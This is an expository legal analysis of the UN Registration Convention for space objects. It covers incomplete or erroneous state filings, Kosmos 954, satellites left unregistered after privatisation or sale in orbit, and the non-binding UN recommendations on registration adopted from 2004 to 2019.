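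The filing for Progress MS-31 has the right numbers in the wrong columns. The spacecraft had a period of 91.37 minutes, an inclination of 51.67 degrees, and high and low points of 348 and 335 km. Russia had no motive for hiding the orbit of a supply ship on its way to the International Space Station. The UN printed the misplaced figures with its usual footnote that the data appear as received. McDowell found a similar error in an older filing, which swapped inclination and period for two objects. He could correct it in his edition because he was working for himself.

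The UN also depends on states to report what later happens to a satellite. In January 2007 China destroyed its weather satellite FY-1C in a test of an anti-satellite weapon. China had registered the satellite but, according to Jakhu and colleagues, did not report its destruction or the resulting debris. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in February 2008. It told the UN that the satellite was no longer in orbit and reported some of the debris, but did not give a reason. Neither country had to register its interceptor, because neither interceptor went into orbit.

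North Korea has used the UN's passive role politically. It joined the Convention in March 2009 and nearly four years later registered Kwangmyongsong 3-2, the satellite it launched in December 2012. North Korea Tech's *DPRK registers satellite with UN* reported that the registration papers contained nothing new about the satellite, but described them as an important step in North Korea's effort to present the launch as peaceful and lawful. The declared function, which included surveying crops, was far more specific than anything the United States files for its military satellites, though the amount of detail in a filing does not indicate whether it is true.

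North Korea registered another satellite after a launch in February 2016. The state news agency, KCNA, announced the registration under the title *Satellite Kwangmyongsong-4 Officially Registered by UN* (2016), which suggests that the UN had made a decision, although there was only a UN document. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon wrote to the Security Council that registration "does not confer legality or legitimacy", according to NK News' *N.Korean satellite registration only a technicality*.

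### Kosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada with a nuclear reactor on board. It scattered radioactive material over 124,000 square kilometres, according to the Canadian government's summary *COSMOS 954*. The Convention's drafters had wanted a way to identify space objects in accidents of this kind.

Kosmos 954 was on the register, but its entry came about two months after the Soviet Union launched it on 18 September 1977. A Soviet note of 17 October, listed in UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with General Assembly Resolution 1721 B (XVI)* (1977), covered launches only up to 16 September, so the satellite had to wait for the next batch. The UN document recording its launch is dated 22 November. If the satellite had fallen in its first two months, Canada would have found no entry.

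The entry would not have warned Canada about the reactor either. The Soviet Union was still filing under Resolution 1721 B, which did not require states to give a satellite's function, and its usual phrase about the upper atmosphere would not have revealed a reactor. American intelligence knew much more. The CIA's *Status of Soviet RORSAT* (1977), dated 5 December, identified Kosmos 954 as a radar satellite for watching the oceans. According to the note, earlier satellites of this type had ended their missions by boosting the part thought to contain the reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for more than 500 years. The analysts also believed that a failsafe would start this manoeuvre if something went wrong.

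Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), shows how the identification happened. The United States offered help within minutes of re-entry. That day a Canadian official, who already had information about a reactor, questioned the Soviet ambassador. The ambassador confirmed that the satellite had been due to re-enter and said pieces might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. Searchers later found a fragment with Cyrillic lettering. A Soviet delegate acknowledged the debris at a COPUOS meeting on 14 February. The Soviet embassy did not say what fuel the reactor used until 21 March, eight weeks after the crash, and it acknowledged the debris in May.

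Canada cited the register in its claim as proof that the Soviet Union had officially reported the launch. This was useful to have in writing because liability falls on the launching state, but the Soviet Union was not disputing the launch. Canada relied on the search operations and the Soviet admissions to conclude that the debris came from Kosmos 954. The entry would have mattered more if the Soviet Union had denied that the satellite was its own, because Canada could then have used the Soviet government's own report against it. Perek saw this as the benefit of registration.

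The clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

### Are vague filings defensible?

The treaty's wording supports governments that say little about a satellite's function. It requires a "general function", and "remote sensing" is one. In Resolution 62/101 (2007), the General Assembly recommended that states provide useful information about function in addition to the general function, which implies that the treaty itself does not require such detail.

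Vague entries also have a practical defence. If a government had to choose between describing a spy satellite and leaving it off the register, it would probably leave it off. The long delay over USA 72 suggests this, as does Prowler, a rumoured American satellite launched in 1990 that appears in neither the US catalogue nor the register. A vague entry at least records that the government launched the object.

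Jakhu and colleagues reject the first argument. They call the function requirement "the most abused aspect of the Convention" and argue that it does not allow a state to hide a satellite's real or main purpose. Their argument is persuasive against the Soviet formula, which described military satellites as scientific. It is weaker against a description that is true but very broad, because the treaty does not define "function".

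The practical defence is sound for a few satellites whose existence is secret, but it doesn't justify the routine use of stock phrases. Russia dropped the Soviet formula and France described its listening satellites openly, and both kept filing. Anyone can already tell from a name like USA 487 that the satellite is not civilian. Vague filings also hide little from other powers, which have their own radars and telescopes. Even hobbyists can fill some of the gaps. Orbital Focus' *International Spaceflight Facts and Figures* uses amateur observations for satellites whose official orbits are secret. Governments without tracking stations lose most, because they have to rely on what others report.

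Neither argument excuses false or missing orbits, since the Convention lists the figures that a state must give. McDowell considers the missing and "manifestly spurious" American data a violation. Jakhu and colleagues propose requiring states to give figures for the satellite after it has separated from its rocket, and to use the working orbit if they give only one set. That rule would have barred the entry for USA 197 without requiring the United States to say what the satellite was for.

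They also want an international system for checking filings. Civilian weather satellites with infrared sensors might detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and a shared data centre could pass the observations to all governments. Such a system could reveal an unreported launch, but not whether a satellite in category C was relaying telephone calls or photographing airfields.

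## Privatised operators and satellites sold in orbit

Jakhu and colleagues attribute 51 of the satellites missing from the UN Register to "turf wars", in which governments disagreed about who should register a satellite or never settled the matter. They think governments left out a third as many on purpose, and secrecy accounts for only a small part of the gaps. Most of the 51 were ordinary communications satellites that nobody wanted to hide. They belonged to international organisations that later became companies, or to companies that bought and sold satellites across borders.

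*Revisiting the Registration Convention* (Ospina, 2000) described how the new satellite businesses of the 1990s were organised. A consortium might put its finances into a holding company in a low-tax country and run its operations under the law of another. The state that registered its satellites was not always the one that filed for their radio frequencies. Ospina thought some of the new operators were unfamiliar with the Convention.

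### Why a sale causes trouble

The state of registry must be one of the launching states. If a company buys a satellite five years after launch and its government took no part in the launch, that government can't become the state of registry. The seller's government can't give up its status as a launching state either. According to Jakhu and colleagues, a launching state keeps that status permanently, and renouncing it unilaterally might be a wrongful act under international law.

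The treaties do not forbid selling a satellite in orbit, and there are ordinary reasons to do it. Kerrest (2012), in *Legal Aspects of Transfer of Ownership and Transfer of Activities*, mentions operators adjusting their fleets, foreign buyers taking over a company, and satellites pledged as security for a loan. Exarchou, Vastaroucha and colleagues, in *Real-Time Challenges for the Registration Regime*, add bankruptcies, privatisations and in-orbit delivery. Under an in-orbit delivery contract, the manufacturer builds the satellite, hires the rocket and hands the satellite over in orbit.

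Liameti, Brouma and Anagnostopoulou (2021), in *Transfer of Ownership In-Orbit*, work through an example. A company in state B launches a satellite from state C, and B registers it. Three years later a company in state E, which had nothing to do with the launch, buys it. The legal roles now come apart:

- B is still the state of registry and has jurisdiction under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, but it cannot grant or revoke the new operator's licence.
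- E must authorise and supervise the operator under Article VI, but it may not register the satellite.
- B and C remain liable for damage as launching states. E does not, although its company is now steering.

Claims for damage in space depend on fault. If the new operator steers the satellite into someone else's, B could therefore argue that the fault lay with a foreign company it no longer supervised.

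Liameti and colleagues try to avoid the problem by separating jurisdiction from registration. Article VIII provides that the state of registry shall "retain" jurisdiction, and they take this to imply that the state already had it through ownership and effective control. Registration would then be evidence of jurisdiction, and could go out of date. They concede that most writers disagree. Exarchou and colleagues, for example, treat registration as the only basis for jurisdiction in space. The majority view is closer to the text, which ties jurisdiction to the registry and does not mention control by an owner. But that view gives B a duty that B cannot carry out in practice.

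None of this arises if the buyer's state was also a launching state. That state can then register the satellite, and both states remain liable.

### INTELSAT and INMARSAT

INTELSAT was an intergovernmental organisation that ran satellites for international telephone and television traffic. An American company, COMSAT, handled its early operations, and the United States registered all of its satellites until 1981, when the registrations stopped. INTELSAT had never accepted the Convention's duties, so it had no registry of its own, and 28 satellites launched between 1981 and 1998 went unregistered.

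Jakhu and colleagues hold the United States, as host country, responsible for registering at least 15 of the 28 satellites and for arranging with France to register the other 13, which were launched on Ariane rockets. The United States appears to read the Convention as making the organisation alone responsible for registration. This reading is hard to defend because an organisation that has not accepted the Convention has no duties under it, which would mean that nobody had to register the satellites. It also conflicts with what the United States did before 1981 and with the definition of a launching state, under which providing the launch site is enough.

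After INTELSAT became a private company, the United States registered the new company's satellites but not the 28 older ones. Most of those had stopped working by the time Jakhu and colleagues wrote, but all were still in orbit.

The UK Space Agency's *UK Supplementary Registry of Outer Space Objects* (2020) lists satellites that Britain has licensed but not registered as a launching state. One of them is Intelsat 603, launched from Florida in March 1990. According to its entry, Britain licensed an Intelsat company in London to operate the satellite in November 2010, and control passed to the Argentine authorities in January 2013, though neither government had launched it. The entry gives no date of notification to the UN.

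INMARSAT, a London-based organisation that provided communications for ships, had no registry either. It too became a private company, and in March 1999 the United Kingdom licensed that company to operate its satellites. In September 2002 the British government gave details of eight of the satellites but denied being the launching state or the state of registry for any of them, in a note that the United Nations published among the filings under the Convention.

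The British note cites Article IV of the Registration Convention, which applies to states of registry, as well as the information-sharing article of the Outer Space Treaty. It gives each satellite's orbit, function and owner, and shows that a British company ran them, but it omits the date and place of launch and the name of any launching state, all of which Article IV requires.

Jakhu and colleagues count nine unregistered INMARSAT satellites launched between 1990 and 1998. The ninth seems to be I2-F1, which Britain licensed on the same day as the others but left out of the note. The supplementary registry gives no date for any notice about it.

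Critics call the British denial questionable because the private company should be assumed to have "procured" the satellites from the old organisation. But the Convention refers to procuring a *launch*, and all nine satellites were in orbit before the company received its licence. Buying a satellite already in orbit doesn't procure its launch. A better complaint is that, under Article VII, Britain should have pressed the organisation it hosted to accept the Convention's duties before privatisation.

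Even if Britain was not a launching state, other countries certainly were. The supplementary registry lists launch sites in Florida for four of the nine satellites, French Guiana for another four, and Baikonur in Kazakhstan for one. None of the governments concerned had registered them by 2017.

Britain kept reporting on the satellites without accepting them as its own. UNOOSA's *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles* (2015) lists an update on I2-F2 and I2-F4, which Britain filed this time under the Outer Space Treaty alone. I2-F4 had reached its disposal orbit almost three years earlier.

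A satellite could go unregistered even when it was passed between two organisations with working registries. Neither the European Space Agency nor EUMETSAT registered Meteosat-6, which was launched while the agency was handing its Meteosat weather satellites over to EUMETSAT.

### Hong Kong and the satellites that moved to China

The United Kingdom had registered the satellites of Hong Kong companies while it governed the territory. When Hong Kong returned to China on 1 July 1997, the satellites had to move to the Chinese register, although their owners had not changed.

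The United Kingdom and China arranged this in matching notes on 27 March 1998. The British note, which the United Nations published a week later, covered AsiaSat-1, AsiaSat-2, Apstar-I and Apstar-IA. The United Kingdom wrote that it had ceased to be the state of registry on 1 July 1997 and asked the Secretary-General to amend the register. In its note, which the United Nations also published, China said that it had been the state of registry since that date and that the satellites were now on Hong Kong's register.

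The transfer worked because all four satellites had launched from Xichang in China. This made China a launching state from the start, so the Convention allowed it to take over the registration. Liameti and colleagues point out that the two countries remained jointly liable.

Even so, the UN Register named the wrong state for almost nine months. Britain sent its note under the paragraph on optional additional information. A fifth satellite, AsiaSat 3, never got an entry. Jakhu and colleagues describe it as lost in the transition between Britain and China.

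### A British satellite on the Swedish register

The television satellite Marcopolo 1, also called BSB-1A, was a harder case. It launched from Florida in August 1989 for British Satellite Broadcasting, and the United Kingdom registered it the following April. In 1996 a Swedish company bought it in orbit and renamed it Sirius 1, although Sweden had played no part in the launch.

Sweden nevertheless included Sirius 1 in its national register as a satellite "bought in orbit in 1996", according to a United Nations page summarising Sweden's note of 1 February 1999. Sweden sent fuller data in October 2000, after the satellite had moved to a new position.

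Jakhu and colleagues suggest that Sweden can be assumed to have taken on the status of a launching state. They see no rule against a state volunteering for that status if no other state successfully objects. But Sweden's filing of October 2000, as published by the United Nations, names only the United States as launching state. Sweden therefore claimed the registration without listing itself as a launching state, although the Convention requires the registering state to be one. The filing also omits Britain, which had registered the satellite as a launching state when a British company owned it at launch.

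It is unclear whether Britain told the UN about the sale. Liameti and colleagues write that Britain moved the satellite to its supplementary registry but did not inform the UN. The supplementary registry lists a notice to the UN, dated 1 February 1999, that a Swedish owner had taken over. Sweden's own note has the same date, so the entry may refer to that.

Accounts of the satellite's retirement also conflict. Liameti and colleagues say that Britain, not Sweden, told the UN when Sirius 1 moved to a graveyard orbit, the higher orbit where operators leave dead satellites. But the British registry lists no date for such a notice. It lists one for the sister satellite Marcopolo 2, on 15 June 2007, so the two may have been confused.

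Sweden and the United Kingdom both still list Sirius 1. The Swedish space agency, Rymdstyrelsen (2025), marks it as bought in orbit. The Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Supplementary Registry of Outer Space Objects* (2025) gives it an orbital period of 435.76 minutes. A satellite at its height takes about 1,436 minutes to complete an orbit, so the first digit is probably missing. The same mistake appears in the 2020 edition.

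### NSS-6 and NSS-7

New Skies Satellites, a company based in The Hague, ordered two communications satellites from Lockheed Martin in the United States. The French company Arianespace launched NSS-7 in April 2002 and NSS-6 that December, both from French territory. Under the contracts, New Skies took ownership of each satellite only once it was in orbit.

No state registered either satellite. UNOOSA's Online Index listed both as unregistered and, based on unofficial information, as "for Netherlands". The Dutch government objected in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003). It said that it was not the launching state, the state of registry or the launching authority, repeating the British denial on INMARSAT almost word for word. It asked the Secretary-General to add this statement to the index entries.

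The Netherlands said it had no duty to report the satellites under Article IV of the Convention, because people "not subject to the jurisdiction or control" of the Netherlands had launched and positioned them before New Skies received them. But it accepted that it had been responsible for their operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty since the transfer, and it claimed jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII.

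#### Did the Dutch buyer procure the launch?

The Netherlands was right to accept responsibility under Article VI, because New Skies was a Dutch company. Whether it was also a launching state depends on what "procures the launching" means.

Jakhu and colleagues think that New Skies procured both the satellites and their launch, whatever the contract said about delivery. *Lost in Space*, a post on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that Lockheed Martin procured the launches by signing the contracts with Arianespace, and that New Skies procured them by ordering the satellites and accepting delivery. That would make France, the United States and the Netherlands all launching states, and the Netherlands would be the natural choice to register the satellites because its company ended up with them.

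Both sources rely partly on publicity from the time. *New Skies’ NSS-6 pan-Asian Satellite Successfully Orbits Earth Following Ariane 4 Launch*, a company release carried by SpaceRef, lists NSS-6 among the six satellites that New Skies had in orbit. This shows that the satellite was for New Skies, which nobody disputed, but not who procured the launch. The release for NSS-7, carried by SpaceNews, says that New Skies would operate the satellite after "delivery in-orbit", which fits the Dutch account.

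The post also argues that by accepting responsibility under Article VI, the Netherlands strengthened the case for making it the state of registry. This doesn't follow directly, because a state can be responsible for operating a satellite without having launched it, as Sweden was for Sirius 1.

In its note, however, the Netherlands argued that the companies behind these launches were not under Dutch jurisdiction, which suggests that the answer would have been different if they had been. It did not argue that a private company's actions could never make its country a launching state. Britain openly accepts that they can in its supplementary registry, which defines a launching state to include one whose nationals procured the launch. The remaining dispute is therefore about what New Skies did.

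In-orbit delivery is a real commercial arrangement and can decide who owns a satellite, which supports the Dutch position. In 2001 an Ariane rocket put the Japanese-ordered satellite BSAT-2b into the wrong orbit. Because the contract was for in-orbit delivery, the American manufacturer still owned the satellite. Jakhu and colleagues remark that US registration officials seem to have been unaware of this.

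Under the treaty, liability does not depend on who owned the satellite at launch. New Skies ordered satellites that it could use only in space, and they were launched to fill its order. In ordinary English, that is procuring a launch, even through a contractor. The Dutch reading would also let two companies decide by contract which governments are liable to third parties. Any government could avoid liability for its satellite buyers' launches by having the buyers take delivery in orbit. The broader reading is therefore better, although the law is unsettled and, even on the Dutch reading, a victim could still claim from France or the United States.

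The Dutch claim to jurisdiction has a different weakness. Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction to the state that carries an object on its registry, and the Netherlands had just denied being the state of registry. The claim makes sense only if a national list can count as a "registry" under that treaty without meeting the conditions of the later Registration Convention. This is arguable, because the treaty does not define "registry".

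The Netherlands later acted as if this view were correct. It listed the satellites in a separate part of its national registry and reported them to the UN under the Outer Space Treaty, noting that they were not registered under the Convention.

Its reports on the New Skies fleet contain much that the Convention does not require. One of them, UN document A/AC.105/1002, covers a satellite launched from Florida in October 1994. It gives the licensee's address, the date New Skies became the legal owner, and the plan for disposing of the satellite.

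NSS-7 was never registered with the UN during its working life of almost 22 years, and its entry still reads "No" beside "United Nations registered". In the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles* (2024), the Netherlands reported that the satellite had moved to a disposal orbit on 25 January 2024. The note is dated three months after the move, a shorter delay than many states take to report a new launch.

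### Other satellites between governments

Several other satellites have gone unregistered because the companies involved were based in different countries. A French rocket launched Protostar 1 in 2008 for the American subsidiary of a Bermuda-based company, and nobody registered it. An Indian rocket launched Spot-7 for a French company in 2014, and the satellite was soon transferred to Azerbaijan. According to Liameti and colleagues, no state registered it at the time.

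Such arrangements do not always fail. An Isle of Man subsidiary of the satellite company SES held British licences for launching SES-1 and SES-2, and the United States then registered both, SES-2 less than two months after its launch in September 2011. SES-3 was launched the same year under a British-based subsidiary and then passed to an American one, but neither country registered it.

When a registered satellite changes hands, its registration usually stays where it is. The British supplementary registry covers several such cases.

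| Satellite | Registered by | What happened later | Change of registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcopolo 2 | United Kingdom, 1991 | A Norwegian company took it over as Thor 1 | None listed |
| NATO IVB | United States, 1994 | NATO passed it to Britain in 2010, and Britain to a private company the same day | None listed |
| JCSAT-4 | Japan, 1998 | Became Intelsat 26, with a British operating licence from 2013 | None listed |
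| Telstar 7 | United States, 2000 | Became Galaxy 27, with a British operating licence from 2013 | None listed |
| Artemis | European Space Agency, 2003 | Avanti, a London company, received a British licence in 2013 | None listed |
| ICO-F2 | Not given | Omnispace, an American company, took it over in 2012 | To the United States |

ICO-F2's registration could move to the United States because the satellite's launch from Florida had made the country a launching state. Norway was in the same position with Marcopolo 2 as Sweden was with its sister satellite, but the registry lists no Norwegian registration for Marcopolo 2.

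Radio frequency filings are treated differently from entries in the UN Register. The ITU's *Change of Notifying Administration* lists the transfer of three Artemis filings in December 2013 from France, acting on behalf of the European Space Agency, to the United Kingdom. Britain issued its operating licence for Artemis ten days later. An operator needs its frequency rights to do business, so it has a reason to get the filings transferred, but it would gain little from a new Register entry.

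### Proposed remedies

The EJIL Blog post proposes that the state from whose territory or facility a satellite is launched should register it, unless another launching state agrees to do so. Where one country runs a launch site in another, as Russia does at Baikonur, the country running the site would be responsible. The rule's main advantage is that launch sites are easy to identify. It would have given all the missing INTELSAT, INMARSAT and New Skies satellites a state of registry. Jakhu and colleagues favour a similar rule for disputes.

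It would also have given France and the United States nominal jurisdiction over satellites that other countries' companies were running. France already registers the parts of rockets launched from its territory, even if a foreign company designed and sold the rocket, according to its reply to a questionnaire published by the United Nations. It treats foreign customers' satellites differently.

The post expects launch states to avoid this burden through contracts. France would make Arianespace require its customer, Lockheed Martin, to secure a registration. Lockheed Martin would pass the requirement on to New Skies, and New Skies would ask the Dutch government for an assurance before signing. SpaceX's contract for the Falcon 9 rocket already has a registration clause.

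Such clauses are a good idea, but they bind companies, and only a government can register a satellite. If New Skies had promised a registration and the Dutch government had refused, New Skies would have been in breach of contract and the satellite would still have been unregistered. The clause needs to require a government's written agreement before launch, while the launch company can still refuse to fly.

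The default rule would be hard to make binding, because states that sell launches could avoid an amendment to the Convention by not accepting it. The post therefore suggests a non-binding General Assembly resolution recommending the rule.

A default would settle who registers a new satellite, but it wouldn't help with one sold years later. Exarchou and colleagues think the old and new states always need an agreement for such a sale. The states could agree on who supervises the satellite and who exercises jurisdiction, and the buyer's state could promise to repay any compensation the seller's state has to pay. The European Space Agency already makes agreements on transfer and registration when it hands over satellites. But such an agreement would not bind a victim, who could still claim from the original launching states.

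National law can make the parties address this before a sale. A Belgian law of 2005 forbids the transfer of effective control of a space object without the minister's permission. A government that must approve a sale can insist on an agreement with the buyer's government first. Exarchou and colleagues warn that prior approval could block many sales and damage the market in second-hand satellites. This concern is fair, but the seller's state has a strong claim to be asked because it carries the liability.

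Liameti and colleagues want to go further, and one of their proposals, taken from Kerrest, is a resolution urging the Secretary-General to accept registrations from states that buy satellites in orbit. They argue that the Secretary-General has already done so with Sirius 1. That is a weak precedent, because recording Sweden's registration was not a ruling in its favour, just as recording North Korea's was not. The proposal has more merit as a practical measure, since the register would then list the government that can give the operator orders.

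Liameti and colleagues also discuss reinterpreting "launching state" to include the buyer's state, and question whether the original launching states should stay liable for ever. Adding a liable state would help victims, but releasing the original ones would be risky. An owner could sell an ageing satellite to a shell company in a country unable to pay, and the original launching states would no longer be liable. They recognise the danger of such "flags of convenience", a term from shipping for ships registered in countries with lax rules, and want registration to require a genuine link between the state and the satellite. The present rule is hard on sellers, but it ensures that a state involved in the launch always remains liable for damage.

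### Transfers since 2020

In April 2025 the United Kingdom reported the transfer of 26 communications satellites from O3b Limited to Astra (GB) Limited. The companies made the transfer on 2 April and the British mission wrote to the UN twelve days later, whereas Sweden took more than two years to report Sirius 1. UNOOSA entered the British data on 30 April, although the United Nations did not issue the document until late July. The filing lists each satellite with its new owner and the date of the transfer.

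This transfer was easy to report because the United Kingdom remained the state of registry throughout. It used the form that UNOOSA drew up after the General Assembly recommended reporting such changes in Resolution 62/101. UNOOSA explains that one of the form's four parts is for a change in the supervision of a space object.

A merger can be harder to detect than a sale of satellites. If a foreign buyer acquires a satellite company's shares, the company may still own the same satellites under the same licence, so the register may need no change even though the people who direct the company are now in another country. If a bankruptcy court sells the satellites themselves to a foreign company, the new supervising state may have no right to register them, as in other sales to foreign buyers.

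Britain's supplementary list grew from 69 entries in October 2020 to 82 in April 2025. It shows how often the licensing state and the state of registry differ. Its growth does not measure sales, because the list includes both satellites bought in orbit and satellites that Britain licensed from the start but left to another launching state to register. The Civil Aviation Authority's *UK supplementary registry* (2026) was in its tenth version by September 2026.

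The additions include the two ELSA-D craft, a "chaser" and a "target" built to test how one spacecraft can capture another. Such servicing craft could separate control of a satellite from its registration without a sale. If a foreign operator used a chaser on one country's register to capture and steer a satellite on another's, the satellite's owner and state of registry would stay the same. The two governments could report this as a change of supervision, but no treaty obliges them to.

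## The General Assembly's recommendations, 2004 to 2019

The unregistered satellites of the 1990s exposed gaps in the Registration Convention. Governments agreed on three non-binding recommendations rather than amending it. The General Assembly adopted resolutions in 2004 and 2007, and COPUOS adopted a guideline in 2019.

One reason to recommend changes rather than amend the Convention is that, under Article IX, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If a majority accepted a 30-day deadline for registering satellites, governments that file late could decline the amendment and continue to file late. For a satellite with two launching states, whether the deadline applied could depend on which state registered it. A recommendation binds nobody, but the Assembly can address it to every state at once, including those outside the Convention, and all parties remain bound by the same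 treaty text.

Governments were also wary of reopening space law. In 2005 China, Greece, Russia and Ukraine wanted the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee to discuss whether to draft a single comprehensive space convention. According to the subcommittee's *Draft report* (2005), some delegations argued that the law was falling behind technology. Others thought the existing treaties adequate, and one warned that the discussion would cast doubt on their status. One delegation wanted any new convention to keep weapons out of space, a much harder subject than registration. The subcommittee could not agree to put the proposal on its agenda, and the four sponsors suspended it.

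### Resolution 59/115: the launching state

The first set of recommendations came from a working group that met from 2000 to 2002 to review the term "launching state". The Assembly adopted the resolution, *Application of the concept of the "launching State"* (2004), without a vote on 10 December 2004. The working group's chairman, Schrogl (2005), notes in *The UN General Assembly Resolution "Application of the concept of the 'launching State'"* that it was the Assembly's first resolution devoted to space law since 1996.

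The draft text in the UN General Assembly's *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (2004) recommends that states consider passing laws to authorise and supervise private space activities, and consider making agreements about liability for joint launches. It also recommends that COPUOS invite states to describe voluntarily how they handle satellites sold in orbit, and that states then consider harmonising those practices.

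Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already required parties to authorise and supervise private operators, so the Assembly added only advice on how to do it. The Assembly also declared that it was neither interpreting the Registration and Liability Conventions nor proposing to amend them. It therefore did not settle what it means to "procure" a launch, the question behind the Dutch dispute over NSS-6 and NSS-7.

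### The review of state practice

The talks on the launching state had shown that registration needed its own review. The United States prompted this review by describing its difficulties with foreign satellites carried on the Space Shuttle. In 2003 the United States and 13 other governments proposed a four-year plan, which the Legal Subcommittee adopted.

Schrogl and Hedman (2007), two of the people who ran the review, give the main account of it in *The results of the UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee Working Group*. The mandate again ruled out changing the Convention or interpreting it authoritatively, so the group could only recommend ways to follow the existing text better.

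Twelve states and the European Space Agency described their practices. The United States was not among the twelve, and neither were China, India, Japan or the United Kingdom. Several of the replies appear in the UN Secretariat's *Practice of States and international organizations in registering space objects* (2004), and they have little in common:

- South Korea usually notified the UN within a month of a launch, although it had no space law yet.
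- France's space agency sent its foreign ministry a summary of new entries twice a year.
- Australia's licensing office periodically asked satellite owners to confirm or update their entries.
- The European Space Agency kept its register closed to the public, left the "state of registry" entry blank, and might wait to see whether a satellite worked before entering it.
- The Netherlands had registered nothing. It listed eight satellites that had at some point been under its jurisdiction or control, the oldest from 1974, and marked all eight as unregistered.

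In January 2005 the UN Secretariat compiled the evidence in a 25-page background paper, *Practice of States and international organizations in registering space objects*. Its annexes include a matrix comparing the practices of states and organisations, a list of objects that more than one party had registered, and a list of objects missing from the register.

According to Schrogl and Hedman's summary of the paper, 16 of the 39 states that had launched space objects were outside the Convention. Only 16 of the Convention's 51 parties had told the UN that they had a national registry. Some governments thought they had to register only what they launched after joining. China had registered several of its foreign launch customers' satellites, while France and the United States registered only the rocket parts from such launches. Russia mentioned its customers' satellites in its filings but did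 not register them.

Most states with their own rockets filed registrations every two months, every quarter or once a year. Others filed case by case, sometimes immediately and sometimes months later. Of the sixteen parties whose objects had fallen back to Earth, only eight had reported any of them.

About 390 of some 5,730 functional objects were unregistered on 1 January 2005, so about 93% were registered. The count almost certainly starts in 1957, although Schrogl and Hedman say it covers launches since 1976. In April 2005 the UN Secretariat issued a correction changing a "1976" in the paper to "1957". Perek's figures also add up to fewer than 2,800 functional objects launched between September 1976 and the end of 1996, far too few for a count starting in 1976 to reach 5,730 by 2005. However, the annex of unregistered objects begins in 1976, so the 390 may leave out some older ones.

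### Resolution 62/101: what to file and who should file it

The working group finished in 2007, after informal talks in Berlin that January. The COPUOS Legal Subcommittee recorded that some delegations thought it too early to turn the conclusions into a General Assembly resolution, while others wanted a resolution because it would make the conclusions more precise and more visible. The General Assembly adopted one, Resolution 62/101, without a vote on 17 December 2007. The UN issued the text the following January as *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008).

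The Assembly first recommended that states join the Convention and, until they do, file information under Resolution 1721 B. It also recommended that international organisations accept the Convention's duties. It then addressed the contents of filings, where the Secretariat had found the most variation.

| Item | Convention | Practice found in 2005 | Resolution 62/101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A designator or registration number | International, national or US catalogue numbers | The international designator |
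| Launch date | Required | Universal time or local time | Coordinated Universal Time |
| Orbit | Basic parameters | First, temporary or final orbit; period sometimes in hours and minutes | Kilometres, minutes and degrees |
| Function | General function | From two words to a full account of the mission | Any further useful information |
| Geostationary position | Not required | Most states gave it | Consider giving it |
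| End of working life | Not required | Not given in the summary | Consider reporting it, and any move to a disposal orbit |
| Re-entry | Required as far as feasible | Half of the parties concerned had reported it | Consider giving an approximate date, if the state can verify it |
| Sale in orbit | Not required | Mostly unreported | Date, new owner or operator, and any new position or function |

Standard units make filings easier to compare and errors easier to spot. But the Assembly did not recommend which orbit a state should report, so that gap in the Convention remained. It did not recommend a deadline either, although one delegation had asked for a reasonable one in 2005.

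The Assembly also recommended that states give UNOOSA the contact details of their focal points, the officials they designate as responsible for their registries. It asked UNOOSA to publish those details, link to national registries on the internet and produce a model registration form.

#### Satellites with several possible registrants

The Assembly also recommended ways to keep satellites from going unregistered. If the states involved in a launch have not agreed who will register a satellite, the state whose territory or facility is used should contact the others to decide. One government is then expected to start the discussion, but the satellite stays unregistered if the states don't agree. States should also encourage their launch companies to advise customers to contact the appropriate government about registration. France had reported in 2004 that its launch operator already included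 a registration clause in its contracts.

When several satellites share a rocket, states should register each one separately. Each should go on the registry of the state responsible for its operation under Article VI, in accordance with international law. This recommendation favours registration by the operator's government over the launch provider's. The reference to international law preserves the Convention's rule that only a launching state can register.

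The Assembly recommended that "a solution should be sought" for international organisations that had not accepted the Convention, and that there should be a backup for cases where their members disagree, but it did not specify either one.

#### After a change of supervision

The resolution refers to a "change in supervision" rather than a transfer of ownership. Schrogl and Hedman explain that negotiators chose the term to match Article VI, which concerns the supervision of private operators. After such a change, the state of registry could send the UN the details in the last row of the table, in cooperation with the state now responsible for the operator. If no state has registered the satellite, the operator's state could send the details. Britain had already done much the same for INMARSAT's satellites in 2002.

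These reports do not transfer the registration or the jurisdiction that goes with it. The working group had heard conflicting views: one was that the original state of registry stops being responsible under Article VI after a transfer, another that only a launching state could ever register a satellite, and a third that any change of jurisdiction needed an agreement among the launching states. By recommending an exchange of information, the Assembly could help people find the new operator without choosing between these positions.

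The wording shows which parts are binding. The preamble restates the treaty's requirements that parties to the Convention "shall" keep a registry, tell the UN about it and send in their information. The recommendations use "should", and those on supervision use only "could". Parties can therefore ignore the model form without breaking any rule, but they still violate the Convention if they file nothing.

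### Guideline A.5

In June 2019, after eight years of work, all 92 members of COPUOS agreed on 21 guidelines for keeping space usable in the long term, according to *Implementing the long term sustainability guidelines*. Guideline A.5 covers registration, and its full text is in UNOOSA's *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* (2021).

The guideline treats registration partly as a safety measure, warning that poor practice may endanger space operations. It also specifies some steps that Resolution 62/101 left vague. The state hosting a launch should contact the other possible launching states before the launch. If a satellite is still unregistered afterwards, the states involved should coordinate to get it registered and include any state that may have jurisdiction and control over it.

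A government that receives a question about an unregistered satellite should answer as soon as practicable. The sender may copy the question to UNOOSA, and the guideline then encourages the recipient to copy its answer there too. This is the closest any of the three instruments comes to a procedure for following up on a missing entry, but it depends on another government asking.

Launching states should request the data they need from launch companies and satellite users. A state registering a spacecraft that will later release others should give their number and names in advance, and keep those names when it registers them separately. States should also report the use of nuclear power in space.

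COPUOS said that all the guidelines were voluntary and created no new legal obligations. Where a guideline repeats a treaty duty, that duty still binds only the governments that have joined the treaty.

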